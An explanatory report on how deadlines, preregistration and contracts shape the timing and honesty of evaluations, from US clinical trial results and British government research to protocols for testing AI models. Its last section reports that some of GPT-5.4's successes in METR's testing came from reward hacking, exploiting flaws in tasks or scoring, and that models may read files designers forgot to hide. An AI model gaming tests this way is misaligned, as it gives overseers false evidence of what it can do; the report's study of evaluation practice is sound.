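An American law of 2007 requires the sponsors of certain drug and device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of last measuring the main outcome. For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled this and let the Food and Drug Administration fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day. Since sponsors must also register these trials, their record of posting results is the best available evidence of what registration and a fixed deadline achieve together.

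*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due, identified from a download of the entire registry in September 2019. It excludes 666 trials that had official permission to delay and any whose status was unclear.

| Results by September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted within a year | 1,722 | 41% |
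| Submitted late | 964 | 23% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36% |

The median delay was 424 days, 59 days over the limit, but the median gives little information about the third of trials that had posted no results.

After adjusting for other features of the trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with sponsors outside industry and government, such as universities. The US government did worst, reporting 31% of its trials on time. Experience mattered even more. The quarter of sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time compared with the quarter with the fewest. This suggests that much of the lateness is administrative, and that sponsors whose staff routinely handle reporting are less likely to miss the deadline. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than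 other sponsors to leave it unreported. Some may have been holding back results they disliked, though the registry does not record motives.

The FDA had not fined anyone, though DeVito and colleagues estimated that it could have collected over $4 billion in fines. They found no public record of any enforcement under the 2017 rule. An FDA official had told them in 2018 that the agency wanted voluntary compliance. The share of trials reporting on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

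Even so, the deadline probably had some effect, because submissions rose steeply as it approached. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials linked to seven universities and found that 46% had posted results on the registry. It cites 77% for trials under American reporting mandates, but the two figures come from different samples, so the law may not explain the whole gap. Without a legal duty, the record can be much worse. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, almost 90% of the universities' due trials had no results on that registry in October 2020, and the law covered only four of the overdue trials. Some of those universities may have published in journals instead.

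*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) examined trials supporting the approval of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of the 101 trials that predated the law's requirements and for all 41 of the later ones, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval. These sponsors had a strong reason to follow the regulator's rules because they needed its approval to sell their product. But the sample excludes drugs that never reached the market, for which a company has less to lose by not posting results.

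The FDA became more active in 2026, when it reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers of their duty to report trial results. Its analysis found that 29.6% of trials lacked results. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined, so the percentage can't show an improvement on the 2019 figure of 36%. The 29.6% also leaves out trials that reported late.

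Until then the FDA had sent only eight formal notices of noncompliance since 2017 and had not fined a sponsor, according to The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*. DeVito told the same outlet that notifying sponsors that they were overdue might be enough to raise the numbers. The agency then went further, sending formal letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October, according to Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*. A company that does not act within 30 days risks further enforcement.

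Sponsors can also meet a deadline without reporting anything useful. A recent analysis of the European Union's trial database found results on time for 49.6% of trials and complete results for only 42%, according to the Russian trade paper Pharmvestnik (*В Европе результаты половины КИ публикуют с нарушением правил раскрытия информации*). Campaigners complained that some sponsors had uploaded blank documents, or a note that they were still processing the data. An agreement on timing therefore has to define what the evaluator must deliver by the deadline.

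### Research that British departments paid for

In 2016, nobody could produce comparable figures for British government research. Sir Stephen Sedley, a retired appeal court judge, investigated its delayed publication that year for Sense about Science, a charity of which he was a trustee. For *Missing Evidence* (Sedley, 2016), his team asked 24 departments and two agencies what research they had commissioned over two years and what had happened to it. Four departments and both agencies supplied full lists. Ten departments replied that finding out would cost too much. The Ministry of Defence's research laboratory thought a search could take up to 160 working days.

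Sedley found good evidence that departments had delayed publishing research, but no recent evidence that they had suppressed it indefinitely. He relied on nine cases, most of which had already reached the press, so his report can't show how common delays were. In *Cock-up, not conspiracy, conceals evidence for policy*, Rutter reads the report mainly as evidence of poor record-keeping.

Political timing was the most prominent cause of delay in these cases. Ministers and their advisers wanted research to appear alongside a policy announcement, or not to clash with one. The head of the Science Media Centre, which helps journalists cover science, told the inquiry that the government held back a 200-page report on mental health because two pages on recession and depression clashed with a major speech on the economy.

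Departments also cited peer review as a reason for publishing late. In June 2013 a committee of officials from three departments approved a review of research on food banks, but the environment department did not publish it until February 2014. A department spokesperson said it had to finish quality checks, while the researchers said that the first peer review had been positive and that the later concerns were about policy. Before the review was published, a welfare minister said food bank use had grown because there were more food banks. The review pointed to sudden financial crises, often connected with changes to benefits.

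Other delays had more routine causes. Officials who had commissioned a study moved to other jobs, and their successors were less confident about releasing it. Some departments did not consider the format of a report until it was nearly due, and some changed the outcomes they wanted halfway through.

One evaluation was published too late to inform the decision it was meant for. The Department of Health ran a pilot that let patients register with a doctor outside their area. It asked the evaluators for an interim report in July 2013, before they had solid data on costs. The final report came out in March 2014, in the same week as a new contract that extended the choice nationwide. Only 43 of 345 eligible practices had joined the pilot, and 15 of those had registered no patients from outside their area. Sedley could not determine whether peer review, revisions, ministers or inertia had caused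 the delay.

An early agreement can also delay publication. Researchers at the University of Sheffield gave the government a draft study of minimum alcohol prices in March 2013. They published it in July, on the day ministers rejected the policy, and explained that they had agreed from the outset to publish alongside the government's response. The public therefore could not use the evidence until ministers had decided.

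Sedley recommended publishing research before the policy that depends on it, or at the latest on the same day. He said contracts should commit departments to prompt publication, and both sides should settle the format, the review process and its timing when they agree the commission. He also wanted a central register that gave a timetable for each study and explained every change. The government replied a year later that departments could already publish everything on a single website, according to *Wednesday 28th June 2017* (2017) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Departments now have to use the Evaluation Registry, which includes expected publication dates and is closer to what he proposed.

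Jonathan Portes, an economist who had worked in the Cabinet Office, warned Sedley that ministers would commission much less research if they had to publish it on a fixed timetable. He preferred independent evaluation offices with protected budgets. Sedley replied that the departments with research registers were among those that commissioned the most research. That is some reassurance, but departments that do a lot of research may also need a register more, so fixed publication dates could still deter commissioning.

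### The Troubled Families evaluation

In 2011 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to "turn around" the lives of 120,000 families in England with problems such as crime, truancy and unemployment. The programme ran from 2012 to 2015 with £448 million of central funding, and the Department for Communities and Local Government paid councils for each family that met set criteria. By those criteria, the programme succeeded with more than 116,000 families.

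The department also commissioned an independent evaluation from Ecorys, a research company. Ecorys subcontracted the hardest part to the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), which linked records from 57 local areas to national data to find out whether the programme had caused the improvements.

The department first expected results in early 2014 and later aimed for the end of 2015, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the transcript of a hearing by the MPs who scrutinise public spending. NIESR's interim findings arrived in late summer 2015. The department's analysts objected to how NIESR had handled the data, and the department asked Anna Vignoles, a Cambridge professor, to review the work.

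In August 2016, before any results had been published, the BBC's *Newsnight* obtained an official evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme. May (2016) reported in *Leaked report casts doubt on Troubled Families programme* that the evaluation had found no "measurable impact" on the programme's targets. NIESR finished its part at the end of August. Ecorys then combined the strands in a final report, *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Day, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), which it completed on 4 October.

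The committee asked for the reports on 5 October. The department published them at about 6pm on 17 October, less than 48 hours before the hearing. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, complained in the Commons that MPs now had 800 pages to read (Hansard, *Points of Order Debate*, 2016).

Melanie Dawes, the department's most senior official, told the Public Accounts Committee that nobody had suppressed anything and that the work had not been finished. She said ministers had chosen the publication date but had no part in the content. Louise Casey, who had run the programme, denied asking anyone to withhold the findings and accused NIESR of leaving out important caveats when speaking to the press. The BBC argued in *Some big lessons from Troubled Families* that the government had known the results since the previous year, and that the leak and the MPs' inquiry seemed to have forced it to publish.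 In December the committee called the delay "unacceptable" and the department "evasive", according to HuffPost UK's *David Cameron's Troubled Families Programme Slammed As Ineffective*.

Portes co-wrote the evaluation. In June 2016, when the evaluation was already months overdue, Sedley quoted him on "politically motivated delays" and "endless redrafting", though Portes was describing government research in general.

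The length of the delay depends on the starting point. The report was more than two and a half years late by the original date and about nine and a half months late by the second. Counting from the final proofread version, the department took a week to publish it, and Dawes pointed out that the government's rules allowed twelve. By then the department had also extended the programme. The second phase began in 2015, with £920 million for another 400,000 families, so a report at the end of that year would still have been too late to inform the decision, though one delivered by the original date would have been early enough.

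The review changed the conclusion. On Vignoles's advice, the report stated only that the evaluation could not prove an impact attributable to the programme, not that the programme had no impact. This wording was more accurate because weak data can hide a real effect. But the department had brought her in after it knew the findings were disappointing, which made even a reasonable correction look suspicious.

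### Separating the causes

| Cause of delay | What an agreement can do | What remains outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator works slowly or has to redo the analysis | Set dates for interim findings and tie payment to them | Honest mistakes and unexpectedly difficult work |
| Data or participants arrive late, or the data are unusable | Set a date for access, rules for judging the data and a fallback analysis | Third parties' records, and patients who do not enrol |
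| The commissioner delays comments, approval or release | Limit the time for comments, then allow the evaluator to publish | A commissioner that breaks its promise when nobody will enforce it |

In the Troubled Families case, the dispute over data and analysis took about a year, the final report took about five weeks, and proofreading and release took 13 days. Final approval was therefore a small part of the delay. However, the people who challenged the data worked for the department whose programme was being evaluated, so an outsider cannot tell how much of that year was needed to resolve problems with the data.

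The two sides could have settled more of that dispute in advance. At the hearing, Hillier asked why they had not agreed on the data and methods before work began, and Dawes answered that nobody had done this kind of evaluation before. That is a fair reason not to fix every calculation, but a weaker one for not deciding what to do if a council's records were incomplete, or who would settle a disagreement. Dawes and Casey described the problem differently to the committee, with Dawes complaining that NIESR had left out data from three councils and Casey that it had accepted flawed data from three. The department could have tested the records from a few councils first, agreed a rule for missing data and named an independent reviewer before anyone saw a result.

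Delay by the commissioner is the easiest kind to control by agreement, because the commissioner mostly chooses to take that time. Some of the contracts Sedley heard about required researchers to give a month's notice before publishing, which he considered reasonable. A month is short compared with a two-year study, though it would be longer than the whole testing period for some AI models. But the food bank contract apparently let the department block publication without giving a reason, so the researchers had little bargaining power when the review stalled.

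Researchers who can publish independently are in a stronger position. In 2007 the Home Office declined to publish a study it had commissioned from the University of Bristol. The study, which advised against raising the minimum age for a marriage visa, came out independently that year. Ministers raised the age anyway, but in 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against the change, partly because the government had no robust evidence that it would deter forced marriages.

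## Surveys of evaluators and of those who commission them

Vaganay could see that outcomes had changed between a department's specification and the final report, but not who had asked for the change or why. Several research teams have asked the people who negotiated such evaluations, who know more about this.

An undergraduate class at the London School of Economics, led by Edward Page, a professor of public policy, carried out the fullest British survey. *Evaluation under contract* (2014) reports the results under the class's course code, as the LSE GV314 Group. The students interviewed 22 researchers before writing their questionnaire. To find academics to survey, they traced those who had written any of 215 reports of government-commissioned research from 2005 onwards, and added others from university websites. They emailed 357 academics, and 204 replied. Commercial researchers had not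 answered the students' early approaches, so the survey leaves out the firms that depend most on government contracts.

### Who wrote the questions

The students looked for political influence at three stages: choosing and designing the research, managing it, and writing it up. Many academics suspected departments of choosing safe policies to evaluate. Only 31% agreed that government is often prepared to commission research that might expose a policy's shortcomings, while 49% disagreed. But 27% of the 215 reports covered pilots and another 44% covered policies less than three years old, so departments were often exposing their own recent work to criticism. Without a list of the policies departments chose not to evaluate, the students couldn't tell how selective departments had been.

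They found a much clearer pattern when they asked who had set the research questions.

| Who set the research questions | Number of researchers | Share whose report supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 43 | 23% |
| The government | 80 | 50% |
| Both together | 44 | 57% |

A gap this large between the first group and the other two would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. The difference between 50% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

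The comments suggest how a department can shape an evaluation's result through its design. One researcher wrote that officials had refused to allow a comparison with a realistic control group, which left the answer "not worth having". Another said that civil servants had replaced the whole sample of case studies with one more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy. A third had heard at the outset that the report was meant to show that the programme was cost-effective.

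Departments may not have caused the difference. A department may write precise questions for a policy it already understands and expects to succeed, and leave the questions open when something has gone wrong. The students had promised anonymity, so they could not compare departments or topics to check this. Nobody knows what share of the policies deserved support. Academics who choose their own questions may be too critical, in which case the 23% would be the misleading figure.

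A reader commenting beneath Page's summary of the study gave the commissioner's side, complaining that academics often accept a department's questions and then pursue their own, and that this is one reason their reports go unread. Ministers also have a legitimate interest in choosing what public money is spent investigating. The LSE result is therefore good evidence that the choice of questions matters, but weaker evidence that departments choose them dishonestly.

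### Half the drafts came back with requests

Most academics felt that officials left them alone once the work had started. Only 17% complained of too much contact, and their reports were no more likely to support the policy than those of researchers who were content with the amount of contact.

Departments applied pressure again at the draft stage. They asked 52% of the academics for substantial changes, meaning changes that affected the interpretation of the findings or the weight given to them. One researcher described an official who had demanded a set of figures because he thought they would flatter the programme, then wanted them taken out of the report. The official's team emailed or called four or five times a day until the figures were removed from the executive summary.

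Among the academics who received such requests, 74% reached a compromise, 20% made the changes and 5% made none. Many explained that they accepted changes to wording but not to substance. According to the LSE GV314 Group, this resistance mostly worked, because the reports that drew requests ended up no more likely to support the policy (about 45%) than the rest (46%).

However, officials probably ask for more changes when a draft is critical. If only 30% of those drafts had supported the policy at first and negotiation raised the share to 45%, the final figures would be the same. The students would have needed to see the drafts to detect the change. Academics also have a reason to remember resisting because, as the group acknowledges, they have a reputation for independence to protect.

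Several respondents found the policy officials responsible for the programme harder to deal with than the officials who manage research, who sometimes defended its integrity. The people who run a programme could also make discussion awkward. One evaluator had to present critical findings at meetings attended by representatives of the organisation running the scheme, whose livelihoods depended on it. The Education Endowment Foundation risks similar awkwardness earlier, when it brings the programme team into its design meetings.

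### How often evaluators meet pressure

The best-known American survey covers a more serious request, that evaluators misrepresent their findings. In *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, Morris and Clark (2013) asked a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association whether a key stakeholder had ever pressured them to do this. Of the 37% who replied, 42% said yes, and 70% of those had been pressured more than once (about 29% of all respondents). The stakeholder usually wanted the results to look more positive, or less negative, than the evaluator thought justified.

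In nearly 40% of episodes, respondents believed the stakeholder knew the request amounted to misrepresentation. They judged that the pressure led to misrepresentation in 16% of episodes. They were least satisfied with the outcome when someone changed a report without their consent.

Evaluators with a bad experience may have been more willing to answer. The true figure for the sample could be anywhere from about 16%, if nobody who ignored the survey had ever experienced pressure, to about 79%, if all of them had. It is probably well inside that range, but the survey does not show where.

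Just under a third of the evaluators who had faced pressure thought anything could have prevented it, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes a better agreement would be enough. But the remedy American and Swiss evaluators suggested most often was a fuller understanding of goals, purposes and roles, according to Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016). Terms of reference and an inception report are partly meant to provide that understanding.

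The Swiss figures come from *Are some countries more prone to pressure evaluators than others?* (Pleger, Sager and colleagues, 2016), which compares surveys from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In all four countries, the main source of influence was the person who had commissioned the evaluation. Requests ranged from softening the wording to misinterpreting the results. German evaluators seemed to meet more pressure than the others but were no readier to give in. Repeated pressure was common everywhere, at 49% in Germany, 70% in the United States and 90% in Switzerland. Social Science Space's summary leaves it unclear whether the German and Swiss percentages, like the American one, count only evaluators who had met pressure at least once, so the ranking may mean little.

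These surveys mostly cover whole careers, so it is hard to estimate from them how likely trouble is in any one evaluation. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, instead asked each researcher about a single published trial of a programme on diet, exercise, sexual health, smoking or substance use. They received replies about 104 of 208 trials. Of the 98 researchers who answered the questions on funders, 18% reported at least one of seven kinds of interference, most often a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable.

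This is easier to reconcile with the American figure than it looks, because a researcher with an 18% chance of interference in each study would have a 45% chance of meeting it at least once in three independent studies. The team found its researchers through published trials, so the 18% probably leaves out the worst cases, in which a funder blocked the trial completely.

McCrabb and colleagues also asked about timing, and five researchers said that a funder had delayed the results until a more favourable moment, such as after an election. Only two reported demands to change the methods or analysis. The questions concerned what happened when researchers came to report their results, after the funder had approved a design, so the answers are compatible with the LSE finding about early influence.

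### What clients remember

This research seldom covers commissioners. In *Don't you forget about me*, Schmidli, Pleger and Hadorn (2022) tried to correct that by surveying American evaluation clients. They distinguished constructive influence, which improves an evaluation (for example, when a client supplies information early), from destructive influence, which distorts or obstructs it.

All the clients who answered the relevant questions had used constructive influence, and 84% had used destructive influence at least once. The 84% overstates the problem, because the list of destructive acts included renegotiating the fee and mentioning how other evaluators would have proceeded. Of 27 clients, 17 had asked an evaluator to rephrase a judgement, eight had asked for parts of a report to be removed, and seven had asked for a more positive presentation. According to the paper's table, seven had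 also told evaluators what results they expected, although its text mentions only one.

A request to rephrase a judgement may be proper if the evaluator has made a factual mistake. *How to Manage Pressure to Change Reports* (2019) argues that evaluators should be open to criticism like anyone else, provided nobody asks them to distort their findings. Conversely, influence that a survey counts as constructive may be harmful. Schmidli and colleagues count a discussion of methods "to improve evaluation quality" as constructive, and 26 of 27 clients had held one. But an official who rejected a realistic control group might sincerely describe the conversation that way.

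Schmidli and colleagues wrote to more than 56,000 addresses but got only 62 usable cases, partly because three-quarters of respondents did not meet the survey's criteria. They do not claim that the clients are representative. Clients who had been dissatisfied with an evaluation were more likely to have used destructive influence, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether the dissatisfaction or the influence came first.

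None of the 32 clients who answered could recall an evaluator accusing them of pressure, and only one of 39 Swiss clients could in an earlier survey. The clients may have forgotten such accusations or preferred not to report them. Evaluators who want another contract may also avoid making them. Of the 18 clients who described their reactions to an unsatisfactory evaluation, four had told evaluators that they would not be considered for future work.

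When Schmidli and colleagues asked how to prevent disputes, 46% of American clients chose a formal evaluation protocol, compared with 6% of Swiss clients. In both countries, far more clients wanted better mutual understanding. However, the question was about avoiding conflict, and a protocol could do that by settling every issue in the client's favour.

The word "pressure" covers quite different things in these surveys, so their percentages cannot be ranked or averaged.

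| Survey | Who answered | Period covered | What counted | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSE GV314 Group | British academics | The latest evaluation | A request for substantial changes to a draft | 52% |
| Morris and Clark | American evaluators | Any time | Pressure to misrepresent findings | 42% |
| McCrabb and colleagues | Authors of published health trials | One trial | Any of seven kinds of interference by a funder | 18% |
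| Schmidli and colleagues | American clients | Any time | Any of several acts, from withholding information to renegotiating fees | 84% |

### When a donor objects

Individual accounts give details that survey percentages can leave out. Storeng and Palmer (2019), in *When ethics and politics collide in global health research*, describe evaluating a major health programme for the donor that paid for it. The donor told them to leave important results out of the final report and pressed them to change the tone of their conclusions. A staff member of an organisation that ran part of the programme threatened to damage their reputations, and their university's, if they published negative findings.

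The account comes from one side of a dispute. *Action to protect the independence and integrity of global health research* (Storeng, Abimbola and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers wrote privately with similar experiences after the account appeared. Some of the pressure came from international charities that had to accept an outside assessment and then kept tight control over it. People with a grievance are the most likely to write, so the letters show that the problem extended beyond one programme but not how common it was.

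Storeng and Palmer also report that donors and their partners use ethical and methodological objections to undermine unwelcome research. Universities' ethics rules are mainly meant to protect vulnerable people from powerful researchers, and work badly when the subject of the research is the more powerful party. *Ethics, consent and social scientists' role in protecting the public interest* adds that a legalistic approach to consent extends those protections to organisations. An organisation that consented to a narrow description of the research could later object that a critical finding lay outside it. The prior agreement should therefore state that the evaluator may report any serious problems found, even if the evaluation questions do not cover them.

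### Designs that the tender fixes

A design can also be poor when nobody has a political motive. For *How does the commissioning process hinder the uptake of complexity-appropriate evaluation?*, Cox and Barbrook-Johnson (2020) interviewed nine British commissioners and ten contractors, mainly about one department's work. They wanted to know why evaluators rarely used methods suited to policies with many interacting causes. They found that much of the reason was the rules for buying research, which grew out of rules for buying physical goods.

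The department writes a specification and invites bids. To keep the competition fair, it normally cannot discuss possible designs with bidders beforehand, and it usually does not tell them the budget, so bidders guess what officials want. If price carries a large share of the marks, they choose familiar, cheap methods, since a better design may not gain enough marks for quality to offset those it loses on price. The specification then becomes the basis of the contract, and officials resist large changes because a losing bidder could complain that the winner is now doing a different job.

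In the training example, the labour ministry drops the question about displaced workers before it invites bids. A firm that proposed comparing whole towns to answer it would cost more than its rivals and might lose marks for departing from the specification. By the time the winning firm writes its inception report, the contract leaves little money or freedom to restore the question.

Timing is also a problem. Departments often have to spend an evaluation budget within one financial year, and approval and procurement use up part of that year. Some commissioners had to keep a design after the policy had changed because they had no time to seek approval for a new one. Others complained of evaluations "bolted on" after the policy was running, when the available data largely determined the method.

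Nineteen interviews, mostly about one department, cannot show how widespread these problems are. The interviewees were mainly researchers, who may blame procurement officials too readily, and Cox and Barbrook-Johnson did not interview any procurement officials. But commissioners and contractors described the same obstacles, which makes the account more convincing than if only one side had complained.

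Their most practical proposal is that the department and its chosen contractor settle the method in a scoping stage before the main work starts. An evaluator who has already won the contract risks less by questioning the design than a bidder does. The department would have to announce the scoping stage in the tender so that every bidder could price it.

### Before the tender goes out

If influence is strongest when the evaluator and commissioner choose the questions, their agreement may record that influence rather than prevent it, and checking the report against the plan later would not reveal it. The same could happen when an evaluator negotiates access alone with an AI developer.

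The LSE figures give little reason to think that involving the evaluator in the discussion solves this problem. Reports based on jointly written questions supported the policy at least as often as reports based on the government's own questions. Both sides may simply have agreed on sensible questions, but the result still makes an evaluator's signature on the plan poor evidence that the scope is adequate.

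Research managers inside a department can help by standing between policy officials and the evaluator, and Page credits them with limiting the effect of political pressure in Britain. But they work for the department, so an outsider such as the finance ministry also needs to see the proposed questions and exclusions. Because of the tender rules, it should see them before the department invites bids. If the ministry first sees them in the inception report, it can still learn that nobody will measure displacement, but adding the question may require a larger budget and a new competition, and the report may then be too late for the October decision.

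## Preregistration protocols for AI evaluations and their first trials

Clinical researchers can structure a trial plan with a checklist such as SPIRIT 2025. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues offer AI evaluators what they believe is the first step-by-step equivalent. They wrote it partly because, in the recent model release reports that the paper cites, developers disclose very little about why they chose certain tests or whether they ran others and left them out.

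### From goals to a registered plan

PREP-Eval has six phases, and the evaluator registers the plan at the end of the third. The first phase covers the purpose of the evaluation, the people who will rely on it, the system under test, the available resources, and a fallback for each foreseeable problem, such as the work taking too long.

Carro and colleagues separate the project's goal from its technical objectives. In one of their examples, a team wants to know whether a new face recognition system performs better than, worse than, or about the same as an old one. The objectives list five measures of performance, the groups to compare by race, gender and age, and conditions such as different lighting. A team that had written down only the goal could test both systems in good light, report the one measure on which the new system did better, and claim to have followed its plan.

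In the second phase, the evaluator chooses the tests, justifies them with a better reason than popularity, and specifies the analysis. In the third, the evaluator adds a timeline and a list of products, then deposits the plan in a repository that records the date. The evaluator can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted outsider.

The registration instructions advise evaluators to remove sensitive or irrelevant details, such as exact timelines, so an outsider could not use the registered plan to show that a report was late. Carro and colleagues suggest that PREP-Eval could serve as the requirements for an evaluation contract, but a commissioner using it that way would need to keep the delivery date in the registered version.

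Testing begins in the fourth phase, usually with a small pilot, and the evaluator documents any changes that result. The fifth phase, analysis, begins with a riskier step, because evaluators are encouraged to explore the data and adjust the analysis plan before they carry it out. If they can see which result each adjustment would produce, they regain much of the freedom that the plan was meant to remove. Readers can at least check the registered version to see that something changed.

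In the last phase, the evaluator writes the final report, explains every deviation from the original plan, and files the report with that plan. Carro and colleagues accept any deviation that the evaluator can explain clearly, so an outsider still has to compare the two documents and judge the explanations.

The protocol is for developers, external evaluators and oversight bodies, but Carro and colleagues expect it to help small and medium-sized teams most, because they often have no established procedure. They consider it unsuitable for very short timelines and purely exploratory work, and most valuable where the results will serve as evidence, as in audits and external reviews. An external test in the three weeks before a new model's release has a very short timeline but is also meant as evidence, so their advice doesn't settle whether to use the protocol there. They also report that the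 AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations, which suggests that a team testing successive models can reuse most of a plan.

The PREP-Eval paper demonstrates the protocol on five published studies and one hypothetical evaluation. The forms for the published studies were filled in afterwards, from what those studies disclosed. These examples show that the protocol fits quite different evaluations, but they cannot show whether evaluators who use it leave out less.

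### Guidance that asks for disclosure afterwards

Most other guidance for AI evaluators covers what they should disclose in the report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under its checklist, a report should identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. It should also give the results that would have proved its conclusions wrong and state whether the developer had preregistered them, though a developer can meet this last requirement by stating that it had not.

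Under one item in STREAM, the developer should state how long it allowed for interpreting the results before it deployed the model. The standard does not set a minimum, but a reader could draw some conclusions if the developer reported two days.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and built a common format for reporting results. Their framework includes preregistration of the design and a protocol written before the run. However, they left such commitments off the card because they wanted only items that can usually be found in published material. They expect evaluators to link to a separate registry instead.

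Their audit of more than 100,000 public results shows why even disclosure would be an improvement. Of the combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second figure to compare it with.

Government guidance puts more emphasis on decisions made before testing. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It begins with defining objectives and choosing tests, then turns to running them and reporting the results. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies, built on the draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which asks evaluators to define what they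 are measuring and excluding before they run anything. If they later refine the prompts or the scoring, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. But NAAIMES's steps for setting objectives and designing the protocol do not include filing a dated copy with anyone, so an evaluator could write the objectives after seeing the scores.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about disclosure too. OpenAI wants reports to state which claim the evaluation tested, how the evaluators set up the model, how much they spent, and how they checked for misleading results. The playbook mentions making choices in advance mainly for comparisons between models, where evaluators can fix a set of standard setups "up front". It is the most specific of these documents on elicitation, and OpenAI also gives evaluators guidance on how to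 bring out its models' full abilities. This guidance can improve a test, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over how outsiders examine its models.

| Guidance | What evaluators settle before testing | What they disclose afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | Purpose, target, methods, analysis and resources, in a dated plan | Results, and every deviation with its explanation |
| STREAM | Nothing directly | Version, safeguards, elicitation, runs, and whether they preregistered the conditions that would disprove the conclusions |
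| Evaluation Cards | Nothing on the card, which can link to a registration | Settings, source of the result and details of the test |
| NIST's draft and NAAIMES | Objectives and choice of tests; NAAIMES adds definitions and exclusions | Results; NAAIMES adds a record of each change to the protocol |
| OpenAI's playbook | Standard setups, for some comparisons | The claim, setup, budget and checks on validity |

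Disclosure helps readers judge the tests an evaluator reports, but they would need a dated list of planned tests to see that the evaluator had dropped four others.

### What a plan for an AI model has to specify

A plan for an AI evaluation needs to name the exact version and checkpoint (the model's saved state at a particular point in training), because a developer may continue training the model until shortly before release. A plan for the training course can refer to "the twelve-week course", and readers will know what the ministry tested.

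The plan also has to state whether the safeguards will be on or off. A model that refuses every dangerous request with its filters on may give expert answers without them. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who publishes only results with the safeguards on makes its model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

Refusals need a scoring rule for the same reason. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 biology questions, answers 30 correctly and gets 10 wrong. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are left out. The first figure is the share of correct answers a user of the protected product would get, while the second is closer to the model's accuracy if it answered every question, though it could be too high if the model mostly refused the harder ones.

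The software around a model affects its evaluation results more than an outsider might expect. OpenAI calls this software a "harness". It lets the model use tools, keep track of a long task and retry after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyberattack exercises when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available. An evaluator whose harness didn't do this would have underestimated the model.

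A plan can also fix the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI cites a test in which the AI Security Institute raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit. The plan can require the evaluator to describe such a result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

An evaluation's result can depend on how many attempts the model gets. If a model completes a task in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The plan therefore has to specify whether the evaluator will report the average success rate or count the task as completed if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI recommends also considering the expected cost of a success. At $50 an attempt, this model would cost an attacker about $1,000 per success, which might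 be cheap for the harm involved. The labour ministry does not have to make this choice, because it cannot put the same trainee through the course 20 times and report the best outcome.

Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop improving their prompts, because without one they could stop as soon as the score fell on the convenient side of a threshold. They might agree to keep doubling the budget until two successive doublings each add less than two percentage points to the score, or until the money runs out.

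The developer might replace the model during testing. The plan could require the evaluator to repeat a fifth of the tests, chosen in advance from every category of risk, on the new version, and to repeat all of them if the scores differ by more than an agreed margin. The report should show which version produced each result and which version the developer released.

### Thirteen hours or six

A scoring rule can change the main finding of an evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task at which the model would succeed at a given rate, such as half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it typically takes a person.

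OpenAI describes METR's evaluation of its GPT-5.4 model, in which the model's successes initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. People who reviewed the runs found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Adjusting for those runs reduced the estimate to about six hours.

In an invented example, a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person eight hours. It succeeds honestly in eight, cheats in four and fails in eight. If the evaluator counts cheating as success, the success rate is 60%, and the 50% time horizon is probably longer than eight hours. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the rate is 40% and the horizon is probably shorter. If the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, the rate is 50%.

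Suppose the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above ten hours. GPT-5.4 would need them under the 13-hour estimate but not under the six-hour one. If the two sides chose the scoring rule after seeing both figures, the developer would have a reason to argue for the six-hour one. Agreeing the rule beforehand would settle which figure to use. The two sides could also agree in advance who reviews the runs and how many they read, which matters because a reviewer who checks only the surprising successes will find less cheating.

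The rule would not settle every case of cheating. A model might read a file that the task's designers forgot to hide, and reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether that counts as cheating. Models also find shortcuts that nobody anticipated, so the plan needs a general definition of cheating and someone to apply it.

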